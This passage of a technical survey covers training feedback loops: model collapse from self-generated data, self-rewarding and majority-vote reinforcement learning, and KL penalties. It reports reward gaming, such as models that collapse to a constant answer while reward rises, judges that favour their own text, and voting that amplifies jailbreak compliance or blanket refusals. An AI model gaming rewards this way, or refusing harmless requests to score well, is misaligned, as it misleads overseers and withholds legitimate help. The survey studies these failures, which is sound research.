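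Marchi and colleagues note that their results still hold if each round includes a limited share of outside data. This data adds a bounded term to the update, which they absorb into ε, and the loop then ends near full collapse instead of exactly at it. In the two-output example at T = 0.9, if 1 percent of each round's data comes from outside and keeps the original 60/40 split, the loop still settles at about 99/1. Larger shares of real data can prevent collapse, as a later section explains.

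### Replacing the data or adding to it

Accumulating data slows the two-output loop. Suppose each round adds as many samples as the original dataset contained. The first round's samples make up half of the data when added, the second round's a third and the tenth round's an eleventh, so each round moves the model less than the one before.

| Earlier data | Temperature | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
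|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 0.9 | 76/24 | 97/3 |
| Replaced | 1.1 | 54/46 | 52/48 |
| Kept | 0.9 | 62/38 | 63/37 |

With accumulation at T = 0.9, the split would take more than 20,000 rounds to reach 76/24. The eventual outcome is the same, but the change would be barely noticeable in a project that runs for ten rounds.

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) tested accumulation with a small language model trained on public-domain novels in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*. At a temperature of 1, the model's prediction loss on unseen books barely rose, by about 0.0001 a round. At 0.7 it rose by 0.0087 a round, so accumulation was clearly insufficient at that temperature.

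They also tried to offset the low temperature by giving the model some extra training in each round on its own samples drawn at a temperature above 1. In a ten-state random process sampled at 0.7, this kept the measured dynamics steady for 5,000 rounds, but they were slightly wrong, because the influence of the current state faded somewhat faster than in the original process. With GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the extra training only slowed the decline. After 15 rounds at a temperature of 0.8, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, was about 980 with the extra training and 1,960 without it.

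Accumulation does not guarantee stability at T = 1 either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions a model can stay accurate even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

### Exponential families and the effect of a prior

The Gaussian belongs to a broad class of models called exponential families, each defined by the averages of a few chosen quantities. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) analysed loops at T = 1 for such models, with new data replacing the old in each round. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit them, chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. This sets the model's averages equal to those in the sample, so each average is a martingale, meaning that its expected value in the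 next round is its current value.

When the averages have upper and lower limits, a martingale of this kind eventually settles in an absorbing state, one that the loop cannot leave. If a model of a coin draws only heads in a round, the next model gives tails a probability of zero. A model that starts at 60 percent heads ends at all heads in 60 percent of runs and all tails in the other 40 percent. With 100 flips a round, the expected variance of a single flip halves about every 69 rounds. In the example at T = 0.9, by contrast, temperature always favours the output that started ahead.

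Checking only a model's average can miss its collapse. When Jangjoo and colleagues gave a model of 20 linked coins a second parameter for how the coins depend on one another, the loop often ended with the same number of heads in every sample, close to the starting average.

A prior changes the outcome. It is a preference for some parameter values over others before the model sees any data, and common training penalties on large weights work in the same way. Jangjoo and colleagues found that with a prior p₀ and m outside data points a round, drawn from a distribution q, the parameters θ keep fluctuating, with the long-run distribution

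$$p(\theta)\;\propto\;p_0(\theta)^2\,\exp\bigl(-2m\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,f_\theta)\bigr).$$

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ. If the expression has a finite total, so that it can be made into a probability distribution, the model does not collapse. A prior alone can be enough to ensure this, and so can a single outside data point each round, even when the model generates millions of its own samples. More samples weaken the pull of the prior or the outside point, but they reduce the noise in the same proportion. Similarly, in the simple recurrence with g = 1 and a weak anchor k, the steady variance is about σ²/(2k), which does not change if σ² and k shrink in the same proportion.

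With m = 0, the formula contains the prior but nothing from the first dataset, so the loop loses what the model learned from that data and keeps the preferences built into its training method. Some priors also fail to prevent collapse. In a Poisson model, which describes counts, the mean still fell to zero with an exponential prior, but a small amount of outside data prevented this.

Jangjoo and colleagues can prevent collapse with one outside data point, but Marchi and colleagues find that a small share of outside data is not enough. Temperature probably explains the difference. At T = 1, the outside point only has to counteract sampling noise, which shrinks as the sample grows, whereas at T = 0.9 the effect of temperature is as strong with a million samples as with a hundred. This explanation is an inference, since neither paper compares the two cases directly.

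### Early experiments and the dispute over realism

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made model collapse widely known. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare outputs, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. It traces both to three sources of error: finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training procedures.

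In their main language experiment, Shumailov et al. trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage, and those continuations became the next round's training data. Perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28, although keeping a tenth of the original data limited the damage. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text that it would never have produced.

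Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that such experiments are weak evidence about the future of large models. They counted eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers and showed that some of them conflict. For example, perplexity in the OPT-125m runs rose and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above its starting point, which counts as collapse under only some of the definitions. They also pointed out that the expected error in the Gaussian theorem of Shumailov and colleagues grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the tails disappear.

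Schaeffer and colleagues objected mainly that many early experiments on collapse deleted all their data after each round, whereas the internet keeps old text when new text appears. They also questioned the timescale of collapse. In a simple model with a fixed list of outputs, the number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. With around a quadrillion words and word fragments of public text, total collapse would take trillions of successive models. They still expected models to lose some rare content, and considered that a real harm.

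Researchers still disagree about how much training on a model's own samples harms it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that a Gaussian loop avoids collapse if a fixed share of its data, however small, is real. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a generator that must keep producing new, valid sentences while its own past outputs appear among its examples. Those outputs do no harm in the strictest version of the task, but they make some less demanding versions impossible.

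Schaeffer and colleagues' objections concern pretraining on web text and apply less strongly to post-training. A post-training round may use only a few thousand responses, as in Sumit and colleagues' trivia loop, and developers often generate fresh responses each time. Such loops are much closer to replacing all the data each round with a small sample, and theory predicts faster change in that case. Post-training usually runs for only a few rounds, which limits the damage from sampling error, but temperature can have a large effect even in that time.

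The original OPT-125m experiment also generated text with beam search, an extreme method that looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it resembles sampling at a very low temperature. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared beam search with other methods over ten generations of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a more recent small model. They used each generation to produce the second half of Wikipedia passages, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the result. The diversity score is higher when a text repeats fewer of its own phrases, and human text scores 88.8. Accuracy is the percentage of words and word fragments that the model predicts correctly.

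| Model and sampling method | Diversity, first to last | Accuracy, first to last | Perplexity, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, T = 1 | 90.8 to 91.6 | 47.9 to 46.8 | 13.4 to 14.8 |
| SmolLM2, T = 0.9 | 83.0 to 24.4 | 47.9 to 46.4 | 13.4 to 23.7 |
| SmolLM2, beam search | 6.8 to 2.9 | 47.9 to 44.0 | 13.4 to 88.9 |
| GPT-2, T = 1 | 94.9 to 99.8 | 38.7 to 32.5 | 29.3 to 58.6 |
| GPT-2, T = 0.9 | 87.8 to 25.1 | 38.8 to 34.5 | 29.2 to 44.6 |

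A temperature of 0.9 cut diversity by about 70 percent in both SmolLM2 and GPT-2, roughly as expected for a loop gain above one. At T = 1, SmolLM2 barely changed, but GPT-2 became more varied than human text and much less like it, and its score for similarity to human writing fell from 90 to 7. This fits the description of T = 1 as marginally stable, since small errors in GPT-2, the weaker model, could build up with nothing to counteract them.

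Training on a model's own samples can also help. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), a model wrote solutions to programming problems at a chosen temperature and then trained on them without testing or filtering them. One round of this improved its code. A change in output probabilities that helps once can still cause harm if a loop keeps repeating it.

### Values, style and factual variety

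The loop experiments above measured text prediction, diversity and coding ability, so any conclusion about values or safety is an inference. The SmolLM2 run at T = 0.9 does seem relevant, because the model lost most of its diversity while its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. When a question has one right answer and the model already favours it, losing diversity does little harm and may even help. But most questions of style have no single right answer, so a model could settle into one tone, length or way of declining a request, and an accuracy test would show almost no change.

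A low sampling temperature can help preserve facts when a model repeatedly processes its own output. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had a model translate news articles back and forth between English and French without retraining. At a temperature near zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two passes and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. But a developer who chose a low temperature for this reason could lose variety if the output later became training data.

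On contested moral or political questions, variety in a model's answers may itself be worth keeping. If a model gives one defensible view 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, the two-output loop at T = 0.9 nearly eliminates the second view within 20 rounds. Raising the temperature afterwards may not bring it back. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested models trained to imitate people's answers to a survey of values. DPO training had greatly narrowed the spread of answers in one 70-billion-parameter model, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased a measure of that spread only from 0.50 to 0.51. Because the narrowing came from training on preferences and not from a loop of self-generated samples, this result shows only that lost variety in values can be hard to recover.

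The effect on safety depends on which kind of reply the model usually gives. Here the two outputs are harmful and harmless replies to a certain kind of request. If 1 percent of replies are harmful at the start, sampling at T = 0.9 makes them rarer each round, while sampling at T = 1.1 raises their share to about 15 percent after ten rounds. If 60 percent are harmful at the start, sampling at T = 0.9 raises their share to 97 percent after twenty rounds. These figures come from the two-output formula and assume no filtering or outside data. Real models apply temperature to each word or word fragment rather than to whole replies, so the actual rates would differ.

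## Training on the model's own grades

In a loop without a grader, only chance and the sampling temperature favour one answer over another. A grader adds deliberate selection to each round, which can move the model a long way in a few rounds. When the model grades its own answers, the direction of that movement depends on its existing preferences.

### Judging pairs of answers

In the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, the model's scores reduce four candidate answers to one pair, a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻. DPO then adjusts the policy π to lower the loss

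$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\rho(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\rho(y^-|x)}\right]\right),$$

where ρ is the reference policy and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The scores do not appear in it, so a win by 4.7 to 4.3 counts as much as a win by 5 to 0. If both answers are bad, the model still learns to prefer one of them. Some self-play methods avoid part of this problem by using a human-written answer as the winner.

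Two rounds of self-rewarding raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9 to 20.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions in which another model judges the answers. The model's grading also improved, with its agreement with the held-out human rankings rising from 78.7 to 81.7 percent of pairs. The average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, which may account for part of the higher win rate because automated judges tend to favour long answers. These tests measured instruction following and did not cover safety.

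### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler grader works for problems with a short final answer: the majority vote, which rewards every response that agrees with the model's most common answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what one full update does under a KL penalty of weight β that measures distance from the current model. If the majority answer has probability p, its new probability is

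$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

The update adds 1/β to the log-odds of the majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct. With β equal to 1, a majority answer that starts at a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95 over three updates, and the probabilities of all the other answers shrink in proportion.

He et al. prove that the model converges on its initial majority answer, provided that this answer stays in the majority and that each update raises its probability. With full updates, the total probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of about e^(−1/β) per round. Real training converges more slowly because each round takes a single gradient step, which achieves only part of a full update.

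For a prompt with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, the loop therefore has two stable resting points. Voting pushes the right answer's probability toward 1 if it starts above one half and toward 0 if it starts below. At either resting point, every response earns the same reward. The training algorithm compares each response's reward with the group average, so it has nothing left to reinforce and the model stops changing.

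Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 prompts, and the model's majority answer is initially right on 600 of them. On those 600, the model gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. On the other 400, it gives its most common wrong answer 50 percent of the time and the right answer 20 percent of the time. If the prompts don't affect one another and β is 1, full updates have the following effect.

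| Round | Responses that are correct | Prompts with a right majority | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 56.1% | 60% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 58.6% | 60% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 59.5% | 60% | 0.97 |
| Limit | 60.0% | 60% | 1.00 |

Accuracy rises by ten percentage points because the model stops making occasional mistakes on the 600 prompts, which outweighs the correct answers it loses on the 400. The model has not solved any new problems. If only 300 prompts had started with a correct majority answer, accuracy would have fallen from 35 to 30 percent, while the average reward would still have risen to 1.

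He and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. They used a different self-generated reward, based on the probability the model gave its own response. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the model's answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

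### How early chance decides the winner

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a vote can go wrong. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or there may be too few samples to show which answer is most common. More samples fix only the second problem. When the most common answer is wrong, more samples make it more likely to win. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.45 and its only rival 0.55, the right answer wins about 41 percent of votes with 5 samples and about 29 percent with 31.

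In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how such chance results add up. They trained three small models on multiple-choice questions with ten options, usually taking eight answers per step. They called a question decided once one option reached a probability of 0.95. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed its answer. The option that prevailed usually emerged much earlier, after a short competition between the two leading options.

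If each option had its own adjustable score, the probability that the runner-up wins would be approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here ζ₀ is the initial gap in log-probability between the two options, η is the effective size of a training step, σ̄ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one of the paper's examples, the runner-up wins 30 percent of the time. Training steps a quarter as large would cut that to about 15 percent. Smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

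In a real network the options share weights, so training that lowers the probability of a trailing option can also shift the gap between the leaders. Questions trained together affect one another in the same way. In groups of 64 questions, the initial leader won 68 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when the questions didn't share weights. Before training, Hwang and colleagues could predict many of these outcomes from the model's starting probabilities and a measurement of how its weights link the options. Their experiments used only single-letter answers and no KL penalty, so the results may differ for longer answers or with a penalty.

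*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the term "correct-answer extinction window" for an early period in which the right answer still appears, but only in a minority of votes. Hwang and colleagues describe a wrong majority as almost impossible to reverse after this period. A labelled example or an outside check would therefore help most early in training, before the vote becomes unanimous.

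### One answer for every problem

If prompts were independent, the worst result would be a confident wrong answer on each prompt where the model's majority answer was wrong at the start. The longer runs of Shafayat and colleagues ended much worse. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems at a time, with 32 responses to each and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. For comparison, they trained the same model with true answers.

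The accuracy tests used three sets of competition problems kept out of training. At first, voting improved accuracy about as fast as true answers did. On two of the three training sets it reached about the same peak, and on all three the peak was roughly double the starting accuracy. With DAPO, a harder training set of 17,398 problems, accuracy under voting peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the run with true answers kept improving. After 1,200 steps, the model trained with voting answered every problem with a few incoherent words or symbols followed by the final answer 1.

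In the 1,000-prompt example, a model that works through each problem might make occasional mistakes. If 95 percent of its responses agree with the majority, it earns an average reward of 0.95. A model that always answers 1 earns 1.00, even on prompts it has never seen, but its accuracy is only 1 percent if 1 is the true answer to ten of the problems. The first model could in principle also earn 1.00, but giving a constant answer is much easier than repeating a long calculation perfectly. The KL penalty in the experiment was too weak to outweigh this advantage.

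The convergence theorem of He and colleagues does not cover this collapse, because it assumes that each prompt keeps its initial majority answer, and very few problems start with a majority for 1. The model can reach the constant answer because it uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that makes 1 more likely on some problems can make it more likely on others. Once 1 wins the vote on those problems too, training on them also makes 1 more likely.

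During the collapse, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped as accuracy fell. A developer tracking only the reward would have thought training was succeeding. The rise in KL divergence was a useful warning, but it could not show whether the model had changed for better or worse.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same failure in science problems. Training with majority voting helped Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, at first, but the model's performance collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, on a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a rotating wheel after deriving the right formula. Both responses earned full reward because the vote compared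 only final answers.

Other self-generated rewards lead to different shortcuts. He et al. compared five of them on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding the probability of a whole response led to very short responses, because every extra word lowers its probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeated words are easy to predict. With majority voting, performance declined more gradually, but even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

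A model's earlier training also affects whether majority voting helps. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialised in mathematics clearly improved with voting. Llama 3.2 3B did not improve until they first trained it on written-out reasoning with correct final answers. Training it on the final solutions alone did not work, even after training on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The reasoning examples gave the model outside information before the loop began, but could not correct its votes once the loop was running.

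### Ways to slow or prevent the collapse

Stopping a run when its accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers avoids the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also tried storing the original model's votes as labels before training. Training on these fixed labels was much more stable than training on the current model's votes, and reached about the same accuracy.

The stored labels work because they prevent a constant answer from earning a reward on every prompt. In the 1,000-prompt example, a model that always answers 1 would earn a reward only where the original majority was 1. The stored votes are a fixed external reference, but they are still wrong on 400 prompts. The loop therefore settles at a setpoint with known kinds of error instead of moving toward one that has no basis in the problems.

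Another remedy was to train on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Shafayat and colleagues chose these either by how often the original model solved them or by how strongly its answers agreed. Selecting by agreement needs no labels, but it can pick problems where the model's answers agree on a wrong answer. Accuracy stayed high through three passes over this smaller set and nearly matched that of training on the whole set with true answers. The average reward soon levelled off near 0.9, which left little to gain from a shortcut. The researchers caution that longer training could still cause a collapse.

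Very small training sets can also be safe. A model trained on the 30 problems of a single mathematics competition settled on a consistent answer to nearly every problem and then had almost nothing left to learn. Its accuracy stayed high. With larger sets, the model still gives inconsistent answers to some problems, so training continues to favor a general shortcut.

Another approach grades the reasoning as well as the answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) checks which candidate answer the model gives the highest probability after each reasoning step. A response scores well if most steps favour its final answer and the most likely answer stops changing early. A separate bonus encourages less predictable reasoning. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, a small Llama model scored 51.2 percent when trained with this reward and 51.8 percent when trained with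 rewards based on true answers.

This lowers the reward for reaching a popular answer through nonsensical reasoning, but every probability in the score still comes from the model itself. The method also needs several different answers to compare, so it could not reveal a mistake if the model already gave the same answer every time. The bonus for varied reasoning may keep the model's answers from becoming identical, though the accuracy results do not show for how long.

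### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority voting works better in short runs than its error rate would lead one to expect. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at a whole batch of prompts instead of one prompt at a time. Each training step adds up the weight changes computed from all the prompts and applies the total to the shared weights. With a typical batch, a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's response to that prompt.

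A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong votes. If 100 wrong votes each cause an error of size 1, the combined error has a size of about 10 when their directions are unrelated and 100 when they all point the same way. The useful parts of the updates share a direction, so in a large batch they can outweigh many unrelated errors.

Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After correcting for the random choice of prompts, they found that the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within measurement error. They then deliberately flipped some of the correct-or-incorrect labels. Flipping 20 percent at random did not change the average direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, the cosine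 between the resulting direction and the correct one, which is 1 when they match, fell to 0.29. When they flipped about 31 percent by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

Because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, training on some problems can correct its majority answer on others. Among 134 difficult problems that were not part of the training run, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The 60 percent limit in the earlier table therefore holds only if training on one prompt does not affect the answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems separately. Its highest-scoring responses to these problems were mostly wrong,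 yet each run still led it to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

A small shared error can still build up. Wilson and colleagues summed the errors from nine training steps and found that the total grew roughly as t^0.59, where t is the number of steps. Purely random errors would grow as t^0.5 over a long run, and a constant bias would grow as t. When they randomly reversed the signs of the same errors, the exponent was 0.54, so the original total grew slightly faster than noise alone would. This resembles integral drift with a small bias partly hidden by noise.

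Their main comparison lasted only 20 steps, while the collapse in the DAPO run came after hundreds. Training on true answers was already ahead after those 20 steps. The share of 500 held-out problems on which the majority answer was right rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with voting and to 84.5 percent with true answers. If a model began to give the same answer to every prompt, the prompts would share an error, and the conditions under which wrong votes cancel out would no longer hold.

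They also found that stored votes from the original model were almost as accurate as votes from the current model, but delivered much less of the improvement that true answers would have produced. Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, found that stored votes led to about the same final accuracy. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so it's unclear from them how much learning a developer gives up for stability.

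### What self-rewarding converges to

Fu and colleagues prove that a self-rewarding loop can become stable even if it starts with a very uncertain model. The proof covers the stylised loop described earlier, in which the reward is the log-probability that the model gives its own response, with no separate judgment of quality.

They measure uncertainty with a quantity called the policy condition number,

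$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)|x)}\right],$$

where y*ₜ(x) is the response to prompt x that the model in round t considers most likely. If that response has a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the rest, κ is the average of 2 and 10, or 6. A value of 1 means that the model is certain of its answer to every prompt. Their contraction result is

$$\kappa_T\le U+q^T(\kappa_0-U),$$

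where U is the level at which the bound settles and q is approximately 1/(1+√(nc)). Here n is the number of training examples per round, and c is the lowest probability that the model ever gives to its favourite response. With n at 10,000 and c at 0.01, q is about 1/11. If U were 1.1, the bound would fall from 6 to about 1.55 after one round and 1.14 after two.

The result depends on several assumptions:

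- The best solution to each round's training objective must be among the policies that the model can represent.
- The minimum confidence c must stay above zero for every prompt and in every round.
- The favourite response must always lead the next most likely one by at least a fixed margin.
- The KL weight β must be no larger than roughly 1/√n.

The condition on confidence already limits κ, because κ cannot exceed 1/c. The condition on β allows very large updates. With 10,000 examples, β would be about 0.01, and an ideal update would raise each probability to the power 101 before rescaling. A 60 to 40 preference would become almost certain in one round.

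Fu and colleagues conclude that the loop overcomes a poor starting model, but in their analysis a poor model is one that assigns low probability to its most likely response. The effect of that low initial probability shrinks over the rounds, but the ideal update never changes which response is most likely. A model that gives a wrong answer 60 percent probability has the same condition number as one that gives the right answer 60 percent, and both probabilities approach 100 percent at the same rate.

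The fixed point in this theorem is a model that is highly confident in its own most likely responses. The model's uncertainty shrinks toward a fixed level only because of positive feedback on its initial preferences. The theorem contains no measure of accuracy, helpfulness or safety, so convergence does not mean that the model behaves well.

The graders in real self-rewarding systems follow written instructions, so they could in principle reject a response that the model finds likely. Measurements suggest they still favour familiar text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that models gave higher ratings than human judges did to text they could easily predict, even when they had not written it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to recognise their own summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. The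 better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

This self-preference varies in size between models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared model judges with human ones. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a rate about 25 percent higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers thought their data too limited to establish a general bias. In a self-rewarding loop, every candidate comes from the same model, so a general preference for its own work cancels out, but a preference for its most typical work remains. Fu and colleagues' reward isolates this second preference.

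### A constitution read by a changing model

A written constitution gives the model a standard outside its own probabilities. In the first stage of Bai and colleagues' method, the model repeatedly criticises and revises its answers to prompts that invite harm, then trains on the revisions. The later stage uses reinforcement learning, with the reward for harmlessness based on a model's choices between pairs of answers.

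A small shift in how the model interprets a written principle can grow as the model trains on its own grades. For example, a principle might ask for the less harmful of two answers to a question about the safe dose of a common painkiller. One answer gives the dose and a warning, and the other refuses. A slightly overcautious model might choose the refusal in 55 percent of such comparisons. If training on those choices makes the next model more cautious, it might choose the refusal 60 percent of the time under the same principle.

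In the simple recurrence, x would be the difference between the model's reading of the constitution and the intended reading, and k would be how strongly the wording pulls the model back toward the intended one. A specific principle, such as one saying that ordinary medical questions deserve an answer, should have a larger k than a general instruction to avoid harm. This is only an analogy, because nobody has measured k for a constitution. It suggests that fixed wording can keep a loop stable where the wording is specific, while the model's reading of vaguer parts drifts.

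Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness scores rose with each successive revision, according to a preference model trained on human judgments, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. The same model made all the revisions, so this tested repeated revision rather than repeated retraining. They also collected the comparisons once instead of having each new policy relabel the data for its successor. The experiment therefore supports using a constitution to train a model, but doesn't test whether models would keep interpreting the constitution the same way over many generations.

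Even one stage of reinforcement learning could overtrain a model. Overtrained models sometimes responded too harshly to harmful requests or added stock reassurances to most of their replies, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Like the constant answer in mathematics, a stock phrase can score well in many situations without suiting each one. When the model reasoned step by step before comparing two answers, its choices tended to be overconfident, so the researchers limited the recorded probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. This reduced the influence of any single judgment, but a consistent bias could still accumulate if the process were repeated.

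*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that directly measured how majority voting affects safety. The training data included jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Voting made refusals more common if the model mostly refused these prompts at first, and made harmful answers more common if it mostly complied. The effect was stronger for refusals, which the paper attributes to the clear signal they produce in a vote.

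Training can thus settle into either safe or unsafe behaviour, just as it can settle on a right or wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Without any new human labels, the same procedure may make a model safer if it usually behaves well and less safe if it usually behaves badly. A single model can also become safer on some types of request and less safe on others. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would earn the maximum reward for agreement and a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful replies.

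## KL penalties and the choice of reference policy

The majority-vote runs that collapsed onto a single answer had a KL penalty throughout, but its weight was only 0.001. How well a penalty prevents collapse depends on its weight and on the reference policy it measures distance from. Developers may keep one reference for all of training, replace it with the latest model every round, or reset it occasionally. The penalty formula is the same in each case, but the loop behaves differently in the long run.

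### The best policy under a fixed reference

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward for response y, ρ the reference policy and β the weight of the penalty. Training seeks the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The balance formula given earlier is the solution. To see why, write it as

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

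where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the definition gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. If one response's reward exceeds another's by Δ, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing it over the other by exp(Δ/β). With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 2.7, so an even split becomes 73/27. Further training against the same reward and reference does not change the optimum.

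A fixed reference also limits how far the optimum can move. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, no response can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under ρ. The KL divergence from ρ cannot exceed R/β, because a policy with a penalty above R would score worse than ρ. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a response can become at most about 22,000 times as likely, and the divergence can be at most 10 nats. A response that ρ gives once in a million times could reach a probability of at most about 2 percent.

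These limits are loose, but they hold in every round, even if the grader changes between rounds. They apply to the optimum, which real training only approximates.

### Replacing the reference every round

Now let each round use the previous round's model as its reference. The optimum in round t multiplies the current policy by exp(r_t/β), and repeating this gives

$$\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}r_j(y)\right).$$

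The rewards add up over the rounds, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move from the original model. With the same gap of 0.1 and β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 148 after five replacements of the reference, and an even split becomes 99.3/0.7. Each round moves the policy at most 0.11 nats from its predecessor, but after five rounds it is 0.65 nats from the original model.

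*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) derives this sum for a reward that stays the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) gives an equivalent result, that after i resets the optimum is the one a fixed reference would give with a penalty of β/i. For example, five rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.02. The effective penalty keeps falling as the rounds continue.

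Errors in the reward add up in the same way, a process called integral drift. Suppose a grader scores flattering answers 0.01 higher than equally good plain ones. With β = 0.1 and a fixed reference, the odds of flattery rise by about 11 percent and stay there, but with a moving reference they reach 148 times their starting value after 50 rounds.

### Rewards that depend on the model's own preferences

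In a self-grading loop, the reward gap can grow as the model changes. This effect is easy to calculate in a simple case with two answers. Let z(t) be the log-odds of the first answer over the second in round t, and suppose the model grades the first answer higher by s times z(t), where s measures how strongly the model's preference affects its grades.

With a fixed reference, the optimum adds the grade gap divided by β to the original log-odds:

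$$z(t+1)=z(0)+\frac{s}{\beta}\,z(t).$$

The loop gain is s/β, so the loop settles only if s is below β. It then approaches z(0)/(1−s/β). With a moving reference, the same grade gap is added to the current log-odds:

$$z(t+1)=\left(1+\frac{s}{\beta}\right)z(t).$$

This gain exceeds one for any positive s, no matter how large β is. The table uses s = 0.05 and β = 0.1 and starts from a 60/40 preference.

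| Round | First answer, fixed reference | First answer, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 67% | 71% |
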